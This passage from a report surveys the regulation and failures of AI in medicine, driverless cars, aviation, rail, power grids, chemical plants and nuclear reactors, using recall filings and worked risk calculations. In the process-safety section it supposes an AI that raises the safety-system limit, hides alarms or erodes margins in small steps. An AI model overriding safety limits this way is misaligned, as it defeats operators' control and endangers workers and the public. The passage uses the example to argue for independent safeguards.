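| Reports of serious incidents | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed | 15 days, 10 for a death, two for a serious threat to public health |

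The EU puts software that informs treatment in a higher risk class the more harm a wrong decision could do. These rules are stricter than the previous law, but many older devices may stay on sale under that law until the end of 2027 or 2028 if they meet certain conditions. Most AI devices that need a notified body's review will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which have been postponed. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler device rules, including a provision similar to the American change control plans.

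It is hard to tell which system protects patients better. Ren and colleagues had to search the websites of regulators in 18 countries to find European safety notices, which don't include usage figures either.

### Too lax or too slow?

Critics of the American system can point to the early recalls and how slowly companies resolve them. When Lee and colleagues checked, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in 2025, and two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The government says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

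Delay also harms patients, but nobody reports those harms. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening. In a country that screens a million women a year, delaying AI support by a year would mean about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, so the number of women who died because of the delay would be much smaller, though there would probably be some.

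People may also refuse to wait for approval. Some with diabetes built their own automated insulin delivery systems before the FDA approved the first commercial one in 2016. When Burnside and colleagues (2022) tested an open-source system in a randomised trial, users spent 14 percentage points more time in the target glucose range than the comparison group. Slow approval left people using the technology without a manufacturer that had to report faults.

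Whether a further study justifies the delay depends on what it is likely to find. Suppose a new device would prevent 20 deaths a year and a study would delay it by six months. During that time, 10 people the device would have saved would die. If a hidden defect would kill 40 people before anyone noticed, the study saves lives on balance only if there is more than a 25% chance that the defect exists and the study finds it. A study of 100 patients would almost certainly miss a defect that kills one user in 5,000, but it could well find that surgeons misread a new display. Finding such errors is a better reason to test navigation systems on patients before sale than measuring rare strokes.

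Detecting rare harms faster after a device goes on sale does more good than delaying the sale. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Regulators could require those data to include the number of operations or days of use for each software version. The FDA could then have seen years ago whether TruDi's problems were growing faster than its use.

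## Transport: failures and approval

Driving software in the United States gets even less review before use than TruDi did. No federal agency tests or approves it before it carries passengers, so much of what outsiders know about its failures comes from recall filings. A filing is stronger evidence than a lawsuit, because lying to the regulator can be a crime, but it is still the company's own account of the fault.

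### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a woman

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise's lawyers hired, traced the second movement to the software that classified collisions. The software had registered a side impact, after which the car was supposed to leave traffic. One camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the perception software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

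So the fallback worked as designed, but acted on a wrong input. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after a collision like this one. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's does now would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

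A safer rule would require positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car before it moves. Banning all movement after a collision would be simpler, but it would leave a damaged car on a railway crossing if it had stopped there.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. One reason it gave was that Cruise had withheld the video of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator that relies on companies to describe their own crashes also needs the right to see the raw logs.

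### Waymo: the officer behind the traffic

A crash on 8 May 2026 led to Waymo's hand-signal recall. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts the company's filing. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the stop line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction seemed clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

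The car may have forgotten the officer's signal, as some press accounts say, or the software may have stored the signal and let it expire, or given more weight to an apparently empty junction. In each case the failure lies between perception and planning, because the car had detected the signal and obeyed it. The interface contract described earlier includes a validity period for every reading. That period might be 0.2 s for a pedestrian's position, but an order to stop remains valid until the officer cancels it, even if the camera loses sight of the officer.

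An order that never expires also causes trouble, because the officer may leave while it is still in force. After a fixed wait, the car could ask a remote agent for help.

The second mistake was to treat a blocked view as a clear road. The hypothetical shuttle must travel 15 m to clear a junction. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², it takes √(2 × 15 / 2) = 3.9 s, and a car at 10 m/s covers 39 m in that time. If a parked lorry hides everything beyond 15 m, an empty list of detected vehicles is no evidence that the shuttle can cross safely.

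Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It filed the recall later that month. US law requires a recall filing even when every vehicle already has the fix, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains in reporting a 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains. Companies therefore often file public recalls of driving software after they have finished the repair.

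### Waymo: eleven entries into closed lanes

The closed-lane recall differs because Waymo filed it without a final remedy. It was also the second recall within six months for much the same behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or the regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures |
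| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo narrowed the operating domain on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | California banned driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

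NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives the autumn counts. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report on the November filing, reports the narrowing of the operating domain.

In its first filing, Waymo said that in the May entries the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a perception failure and the second a planning failure. A better cone detector would fix only the first, because a planner avoiding a braking lorry may still steer between two cones that the software has recognised. Waymo's June update addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when the software detected a possible construction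 zone.

Waymo hasn't publicly explained why the entries resumed, or exactly how it narrowed the operating domain on 6 November. Any such limit works only if the car or the company knows where the closed lanes are. Lists of planned roadworks miss emergency closures and crews who set out cones early, and a limit that relies on the car to recognise a closure depends on the ability that has just failed. A ban on all freeways avoids this problem, since a map is enough to enforce it.

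The entries also tend to cluster. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on one day in May, and three entered the same closure on US Highway 101 in November. The cars run similar software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next probably will too. The total of 11 entries is therefore hard to interpret. Three were in one closure, so the cars entered at most nine different closures, and possibly only four or five.

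According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November, so they probably belong to the eight, not to the three of 9 November. On 6 November another car tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. No sign or cone marks the closure, so the car has to infer from the way the police are driving that it must stay behind them.

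Waymo says none of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. By the zero-failure rule, 11 entries without a collision rule out only a collision chance above about one in four per entry. They rule out even less here because several of the cars entered the same closure. Waymo's good overall crash record is also little evidence about the risk to a road crew behind the cones. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger says that in May his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone and that police chased it. This is one person's account, but it fits the first filing's statement that the cars may "drive at speed" in such zones.

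To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. CBS News doesn't mention a numerical threshold. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would have to pass about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one. The closures would have to be different, because a hundred cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one. Waymo can collect some of this evidence with specialists behind the wheel, which the ban still allows.

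### The Tesla crash in Texas

In a supervised car, the driver is supposed to catch mistakes like these. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The Star's *US auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that the car was using an automated driving feature and that NHTSA opened an investigation on 22 June. Opening an investigation doesn't establish the allegation that the feature caused the crash.

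NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active at any time in the 30 s before the crash. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 750 m in that time, so a crash can count even if the driver switched the system off hundreds of metres earlier. Investigators need the car's log to tell whether the system was still active when the car crashed.

| Possible explanation | What the log would show | Link that failed |
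|---|---|---|
| The software drove towards the house | Steering or acceleration commands from the software, and no input from the driver | Perception or planning |
| The driver pressed the accelerator by mistake | The pedal going down before the speed rises | The driver, and perhaps a design that lets the pedal override automatic braking |
| The driver had just switched the feature off | The feature inactive for the last few seconds | The handover |
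| The car didn't obey a correct command | A braking command without matching deceleration | The actuators |

More than one part of a system can fail. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, had his foot on the accelerator while reaching for his phone. A jury still found Tesla one-third responsible in 2025. A verdict assigns legal responsibility but doesn't identify the technical fault.

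In 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. The agency found that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. This finding makes a similar failure in Texas plausible, but it isn't evidence about what happened there.

### What the four road standards ask for

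Four documents guide safety work on automated vehicles. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard, specifies what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must contain.

| Standard | What it asks the developer to do | What it would mean for closed lanes |
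|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Grade each hazard and apply stricter methods to the worse ones | Show that a failed camera or processor can't steer the car into the cones |
| ISO 21448 | Find conditions that defeat a working design, and search for unknown ones | Treat cones, ramp signs and traffic breaks as such conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive requirements for the AI and its data, argue that it meets them, and monitor it in use | Specify which kinds of closure the training and test data must contain |
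| UL 4600 | Write a complete safety case, have it assessed independently, and track indicators in service | Count lane entries as evidence against the case, even without a collision |

ISO 26262 gives each hazard one of four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Engineers rate the hazard's severity from 1 to 3, how often the situation arises from 1 to 4, and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm from 1 to 3. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

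If the hypothetical shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian, the injury could be fatal (3). Pedestrians are common (4) and nobody on board can intervene (3), so the total is 10 and the grade is D. For a supervised car, a developer might claim that at least 99% of drivers would brake in time, which would lower the last rating to 1 and the grade to B. This assumption about drivers greatly reduces the work the developer must do on the software, and the evidence on how attention fades during monitoring is a good reason to challenge it.

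This grading does not catch a network that mistakes a gap between cones for an open lane, because nothing has broken. Under ISO 21448, developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then work to shrink the two hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Closed ramps were plainly in the known group for Waymo after April 2026. Estimating how much remains in the unknown hazardous group is harder, and developers largely choose the methods and the target themselves.

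UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address unless it explains why they don't apply. These lists help prevent oversights, and a reviewer using one would probably have asked Cruise what its car did after hitting someone. But the standard doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance, and a company can address every topic badly. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how accurate a pedestrian detector must be either. American law doesn't require any of the four.

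### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether driving software recognises a closed lane. The federal regulator, NHTSA, investigates defects afterwards and, if necessary, orders a recall.

States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that California rules adopted on 28 April let the DMV impose targeted restrictions and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The DMV had earlier stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in the state, but under the new rules it could ban Waymo's cars from freeways and leave its city service running.

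Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which a public authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. UN Regulation 157, for cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, shows how specific such a rule can be. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

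v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. Shedding that difference by braking at 6 m/s² takes a distance of v²/(2 × 6), which the gap closes in v/(2 × 6) seconds at the original speed, and the other 0.35 s allows for delay. If the car is 10 m/s faster, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s. A car that hits a vehicle cutting in 13 m ahead, after a visible movement of that length, fails the test. American federal law has no equivalent.

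Nobody has a formula like this for a police officer's gestures. For situations like that, which can't be described by a few distances and speeds, the authority audits the company's safety management and documents, and runs a sample of tests.

A 2022 EU regulation extends type approval to driverless vehicles. As adopted, it limited approval to small series of at most 1,500 vehicles per type a year and let member states decide where the vehicles may drive. It suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At full speed, the shuttle would cover 360 million km in that time. The shuttle's own limit is one severe collision per 10 million km, or 278,000 hours at full speed. This meets the EU target only if no more than one in 36 severe collisions kills someone.

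In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft worldwide regulation for automated driving and sent it to the responsible UN forum for a vote planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the company and monitoring in service. The package includes a version for countries that use self-certification. Adoption by the UN doesn't by itself change American law, so a company planning a launch should check which countries apply the final text.

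A type-approval authority that tested closed lanes might well have found the fault in Waymo's cars. But approval before sale also has to cover significant software changes, and Waymo began installing its first remedy four weeks after the cars entered closed lanes in May. A slower process would have delayed the repair, though it might also have shown that the repair was incomplete before the cars went back.

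### Aviation: almost nothing learned has been approved

Aviation authorities approve a design before it enters service. For airliners, they expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace every written requirement to code and tests. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

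A neural network can satisfy the coverage rule without becoming any more trustworthy. It performs nearly the same additions and multiplications for every picture, so testing it on a few pictures may run all of its code. Its output for a new picture depends on millions of trained numbers that nobody can trace to a requirement such as "detect the runway".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is filling this gap with "learning assurance". The developer specifies the data, shows that they cover the operating domain, tests the trained model on unseen data, and checks that the model behaves the same way once installed on the aircraft's computer. EASA also sorts AI by its role. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and level 3 AI acts largely on its own. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed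 rules on trustworthy AI for consultation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a narrower roadmap in 2024 that concentrates on safety, while EASA also asks about ethics and explanations. The roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use, and treats the second as a much harder problem. The FAA wants to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm and to build on existing certification methods.

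Both agencies hope to rely on a joint industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its first version is meant for models that are trained on labelled examples and then stay fixed. The committee missed its publication dates, and the document was still a draft at the start of 2026. Until the final version is published and the agencies accept it, applicants must agree on special conditions with the agency case by case.

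By early 2026, neither agency was publicly known to have certified a neural network for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, but it uses conventional software. It relies on satellite navigation and a stored database of airports, so it doesn't have to recognise a runway in a camera image.

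Airbus has shown that an airliner can take off and land by itself using a learned image-recognition system. In a project that ended in 2020, it made six test flights with five take-offs and landings each. Even if all 30 landings went perfectly, they rule out only a failure rate above about 10%. The project set out to show that the technique works, but certification requires evidence of how rarely it fails.

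### Rail: a strong guard that can't see a tree

Railways already have a nearly ideal guard in the European Train Control System (ETCS). Trackside equipment sends each train a limit on how far it may go, and an onboard computer calculates the braking this requires and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Equipment on the track detects which sections other trains occupy, so the system needs no camera. An AI could drive the train under this system, and as long as the guard, its data and the brakes worked, no speed command from the AI could take the train past its limit.

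But the track provides no information about a fallen tree or a car stuck on a crossing. A human driver looks out for those, so a driverless train on an open line needs obstacle detection, which poses the same difficulty for rail as for road. The train also has to detect obstacles from much farther away. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² takes 44.4² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,400 m to stop, compared with 15 m for the shuttle.

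Railways can reduce the need for obstacle detection on the train by keeping people off the track or by putting detectors beside it. Driverless metros run in tunnels or behind fences, often with doors along the platform edge. Some British level crossings have trackside radar and lidar that check that the crossing is empty before the signals let a train through. Such a detector covers one patch of ground with a fixed background, so it can be much simpler than one on a moving train, and it reports an obstruction while the train can still stop.

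EU rules let a railway justify a new risk by following recognised codes of practice, by comparison with a similar system already in use, or by an explicit estimate of the risk. An independent body checks the result. The first two methods can hardly be used for a learned obstacle detector on an open line, which is why the driverless regional train studied by Schnitzer and colleagues needed such a detailed argument. Matching a human driver is a lower standard than it sounds, since a driver who sees a tree 500 m ahead can't stop in time from 160 km/h either. A learned detector might match a driver before it could meet SIL 4, the usual safety integrity level for train protection.

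### Evidence that one assessor accepts and another refuses

| Evidence | Who could accept it | Who would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own certificate | NHTSA, for the federal vehicle standards | Authorities in European road transport, aviation and rail, which require outside approval |
| A driver who must watch and intervene | Road authorities, for driver assistance | Any assessor of a driverless vehicle |
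| A stop as the fallback | Rail assessors, in most places, and road assessors for a slow shuttle | An aviation assessor, for an aircraft in flight |
| Hundreds of millions of miles with few serious crashes | A road regulator, as evidence about a service already running | An aviation assessor, for a function that must almost never fail |
| A learned detector without a proven failure rate | A rail assessor, as an addition to a human driver | The same assessor, as a replacement for train protection |

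Part of the disagreement comes from how rare failures have to be. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 mph, their 271 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. Even with no serious failures, that much driving would only support a claim of at most one failure per 4.5 million hours, which is about 200 times too weak for an airliner's most critical functions. An aviation assessor would also object that the software changed many times over those miles.

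Approval also depends on what the learned system would replace. Human drivers kill many people, so a road regulator can reasonably approve a learned system that is imperfect but clearly safer than they are. An airliner's equipment is already so reliable that a learned replacement could easily make things worse. The same is true of train protection, but not of watching for obstacles on the track, which still depends on a person's eyesight.

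Some of the difference is historical, and not all of it is defensible. A road crew has no more control over an approaching robotaxi than an airline passenger has over the autopilot. Yet the California DMV demanded proof that Waymo's cars could handle closed lanes only after the cars had driven into them, whereas in aviation the company would have had to satisfy an authority before the first flight.

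## Energy: failures and approval

Energy companies have mostly avoided the question of how to approve a learned controller by not giving AI control of anything that could kill people quickly. AI usually provides a forecast or advice, and a person or conventional equipment acts on it.

| Task | AI's role in 2026 | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Routine use | Leave the grid short of reserve power |
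| Predicting equipment failures | Routine use | Miss a failing generator, or take a healthy one out of service |
| Advising grid operators | Use at some companies | Lead an operator to overload a line |
| Ordering balancing power | Automatic in Switzerland | Order too much or too little |
| Switching lines and substations | Trials, and advice in some control rooms | Start a chain of line failures |
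| Controlling voltage | Mostly research | Damage equipment or black out a region |
| Emergency shutdown of a chemical plant | None, by standard practice | Fail to stop a runaway reaction |
| Reactor protection | None | Fail to shut down the reactor |

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning for forecasting and for advising staff in real time. Even these uses need care. Suppose a company has 100 generators that each fail once in ten years, and software checks each one daily with a 1% chance of a false warning. The company gets 365 false warnings a year and at most ten real ones, so about 97% of warnings are false and staff will soon learn to ignore them.

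Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, pays power plants to produce more or less when generation and consumption don't match. Steiner, who works for Swissgrid, writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that AI has chosen and activated this "control energy" fully automatically since 2025, while operators regularly check the results. Steiner gives no error rate. A mistake would probably cost money before it endangered anyone. Engineers design continental Europe's grid so that suddenly losing 3,000 MW shifts its frequency by no more than about 0.2 Hz. An order wrong by 200 MW would therefore shift it by roughly 0.013 Hz, which other reserves can correct.

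### How a fault reaches people

Hospitals have backup generators, but many people who depend on a breathing machine at home don't. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, three members of a Spanish family reportedly died from the fumes of a generator they were using to power a breathing machine. Power cuts also stop lifts, water pumps and air conditioning. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 North American blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A fault in a chemical plant or nuclear reactor can harm people more directly, through an explosion or a release of toxic or radioactive material.

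No public investigation is known to have traced a death or a major outage to AI that was controlling or advising a grid, process plant or reactor. The most likely counterexamples had other causes. Investigators attributed the 2025 blackout to rising voltages that the grid's conventional controls failed to contain. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia using about 1,500 MW disconnected almost at once after a fault on a power line, but AI was involved only as one of the uses of that electricity.

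This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. AI controls very little in this industry, so it has had few chances to cause a disaster. Its part in an accident could also go unnoticed. If a learned forecast left a grid short of reserve power, investigators might record only a forecasting error.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

A failure in conventional software has already caused a control room to lose track of its grid. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped processing new alarms without warning. Operators could still view displays of the grid, though these later became slow to refresh. They took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

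At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, the first while carrying less than half its rated load. Technicians restarted a server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. The operators didn't realise that their alarms had failed until about 15:42. The cascade that blacked out the region began at 16:06.

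The official investigation found that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the larger blackout. The operators had no reason to do something so drastic while their alarm list looked normal. A test alarm every minute, with a horn that sounds if the test alarm fails to arrive, would have revealed the alarm fault by about 14:15. An AI adviser needs the same check on its inputs, because one that relied on FirstEnergy's alarm list would also have reported no problem.

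### One switching decision

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one line or other major component. Suppose wind farms send 180 MW to a city over three lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. Line 1 is half as long as the others, so it carries twice as much power as either of them. If line 2 fails, line 1 carries 120 MW, which breaks the rule.

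The AI proposes closing line 4, which is as long as lines 2 and 3. Operators normally leave it open because connecting it increases the current that would flow in a short circuit. A power-flow simulation then calculates the load on every line, in megawatts.

| Situation | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 4 open | 90 | 45 | 45 | – | Yes |
| Line 4 open, line 2 fails | 120 | – | 60 | – | No |
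| Line 4 closed | 72 | 36 | 36 | 36 | Yes |
| Line 4 closed, line 1 fails | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Line 4 closed, line 2 fails | 90 | – | 45 | 45 | Yes |

Losing line 3 or line 4 has the same effect as losing line 2, so the proposal passes. These figures don't cover the larger short-circuit current, so the operator still has to check that the circuit breakers can interrupt it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* lists voltage and protection limits alongside line limits and the N-1 rule. If those checks pass too, the operator approves the switch.

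Now suppose a crew takes line 3 out for urgent repairs the next day and nobody updates the grid model. Line 4 has merely replaced line 3. Because the model includes line 3, the simulation still shows that the grid can survive the loss of line 2. If line 2 fails, line 1 has to carry 120 MW and its protection disconnects it. Line 4 then has to carry all 180 MW and disconnects too, and the city loses its supply from the wind farms.

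Other outdated values can have a similar effect. On a hot day without wind, line 1 cools more slowly, and its real limit might be 85 MW, but the simulation would still approve a load of 90 MW. If the wind farms produced 210 MW instead of the forecast 180 MW, losing line 2 would put 105 MW on line 1.

In each case the arithmetic is correct but the data are wrong. Comparing the model's predictions with meter readings from the lines would help, but adding a second simulator that uses the same grid model wouldn't. With line 3 out, line 1 carries 90 MW while the model predicts 72 MW, and a difference that large should suspend the approval until someone explains it.

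A related failure contributed to the 2003 blackout. The region's reliability organisation used a program to estimate the state of the grid from measurements. A technician stopped its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgot to restart them. Later the program couldn't find a solution because it had the wrong status for a line in Ohio. It was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

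### What the grid trials have found

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a tool much like the one in the invented example. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe it in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers part of a 110 kV network with nine controllable substations and runs the evening before, when operators can wait about an hour for an answer. A fast, simplified calculation screens the possible arrangements, taking into account the loss of single components. The tool then selects 20 to 30 plans for the day, and TenneT's existing operational simulator recalculates them in more detail. Operators see the results and choose among the plans.

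In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call the tool the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. They say it presents evidence for and against several options, which discourages operators from just accepting or rejecting one recommendation. But the first version used search and optimisation, and the steps that Viebahn and colleagues describe include no trained network, so its record is not evidence about learned controllers.

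Viebahn and colleagues, most of whom work for TenneT or the company that helped build the tool, report that the tool's plans were significantly better than both leaving the grid unchanged and using the plans operators already knew. In a separate study that included all the tool's users, operators rated it highly on almost every measure. These ratings show that operators like using the tool, but not that they would notice a bad plan, such as one based on an outdated grid model.

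Other projects are at a similar stage. A survey by NESO, Britain's grid operator, found tools for rearranging networks at least partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but still limited to test environments or control-room support. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, commercial tools mainly address overheating lines, and voltage and stability remain largely unexplored. A plan can therefore satisfy every line limit and still cause the kind of voltage problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal. The German project *InnOpTEM* developed four methods, one using learned agents, mainly to support human decisions.

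AI4REALNET, a European research project, brings together grid, railway and air traffic operators to develop AI assistants. In the project's perspective paper, Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who still search for solutions by hand and test them in simulators, with little automated help. They want an assistant that also learns from operators' feedback, but if operators approve bad plans, the assistant will learn to propose more of them. This paper and the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out what such assistants should do, but provide no evidence that the assistants make control rooms safer.

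### Why a plant keeps its shutdown system separate

In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at Buncefield in England stuck, so the control-room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held it in its working position. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. Two layers of protection had failed together in an accident that involved no AI.

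Process engineers plan for such failures with several layers of protection. In a hypothetical chemical plant, the control system lets a reactor overheat once every ten years, and three further layers can prevent an explosion.

| Layer | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|
| An alarm sounds and an operator cools the reactor | 1 in 10 |
| A separate safety system shuts the reactor down | 1 in 100 |
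| A relief valve releases the pressure | 1 in 100 |

If the layers fail independently, an explosion happens once in 10 × 10 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 years. Suppose the company lets AI control the temperature and also change the limit at which the safety system acts. If the AI wrongly decides that a higher temperature is fine, it can raise both the temperature and the limit. The safety system no longer protects against that mistake, and the interval between explosions falls to 10,000 years. If the AI also decides which alarms operators see, the interval falls to 1,000 years.

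This is why IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, calls for keeping the safety system separate from ordinary control. Koelemij (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. He would let AI advise, optimise and coordinate, but never change shutdown logic or safety limits, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. This is a consultant's opinion, though it follows long-established practice.

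The AI can still cause harm despite this separation. If it runs the reactor hotter to increase output, and dangerous overheating then happens once a year instead of once every ten years, explosions become ten times as frequent even with all the layers intact. Koelemij also warns of small changes that each look reasonable but together use up the safety margin. If the AI raises the temperature by 0.5°C a day, a rule that allows up to 1°C per change will never stop it, although the reactor will be 10°C hotter after 20 days. The plant also needs a fixed maximum temperature that the AI can't change.

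### Nuclear regulators

A reactor protection system inserts the control rods when measurements such as pressure or neutron levels pass set limits. AI currently has no part in this. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* says that nuclear plants are using AI mainly for tasks that don't affect safety.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, published an assessment of its rules in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute carried it out. It covered the regulations and more than 500 guides, and found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI. (The commission's website now calls AI "super intelligence", but it uses the term for ordinary machine learning too.)

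*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation by a data scientist at the commission, counts 71 guides with potential gaps, so "generally sufficient" is less reassuring than it sounds. Some guides assume that a person will perform an action that software might take over. Others describe tests before start-up or during operation that may leave out the AI. Dennis says existing AI standards don't readily fill these gaps, and that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. A company may therefore be free to propose AI without knowing what evidence would be enough.

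The working group would rather write guidance than new regulations, which it placed among the least desirable of nine options. This preference is sensible while the uses are minor, because guidance is quicker to change. The assessment had recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and documenting predictions.

Rare events are a particular problem for learned models. To predict whether emergency cooling would protect the fuel after a large pipe break, a network would have to learn almost entirely from simulations, because there are hardly any real examples. Its predictions would then contain any errors in the simulations as well as its own. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that the assessment expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. They work for a company developing a system built on that principle, so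 they have an interest in the conclusion.

The other major concern is a software fault that disables every safety channel at once. A reactor typically has four protection channels, any two of which can shut it down, but that doesn't help if all four run the same faulty program. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience in which such faults are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems, and using different designs is the established defence. Regulators therefore ask what would happen if all the digital channels failed together, and usually expect the reactor to have a different means of shutting down. Four differently designed neural networks would be a poor substitute because such networks often make the same mistakes.

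Pressure for more autonomy may come from microreactors, small units that companies hope to install in remote places with few staff. Grosvenor and colleagues say that the commission anticipated autonomous operation in a rule it proposed for microreactors in 2026. Some designs are meant to cool themselves without pumps or operators. If tests confirm that, the physical design would limit the harm a bad command could do, and the software would need to meet a less demanding target than in a large reactor.

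### Official guidance for plants and grids

Security agencies from seven countries have published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It calls for human involvement wherever AI influences control, and for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI performs badly.

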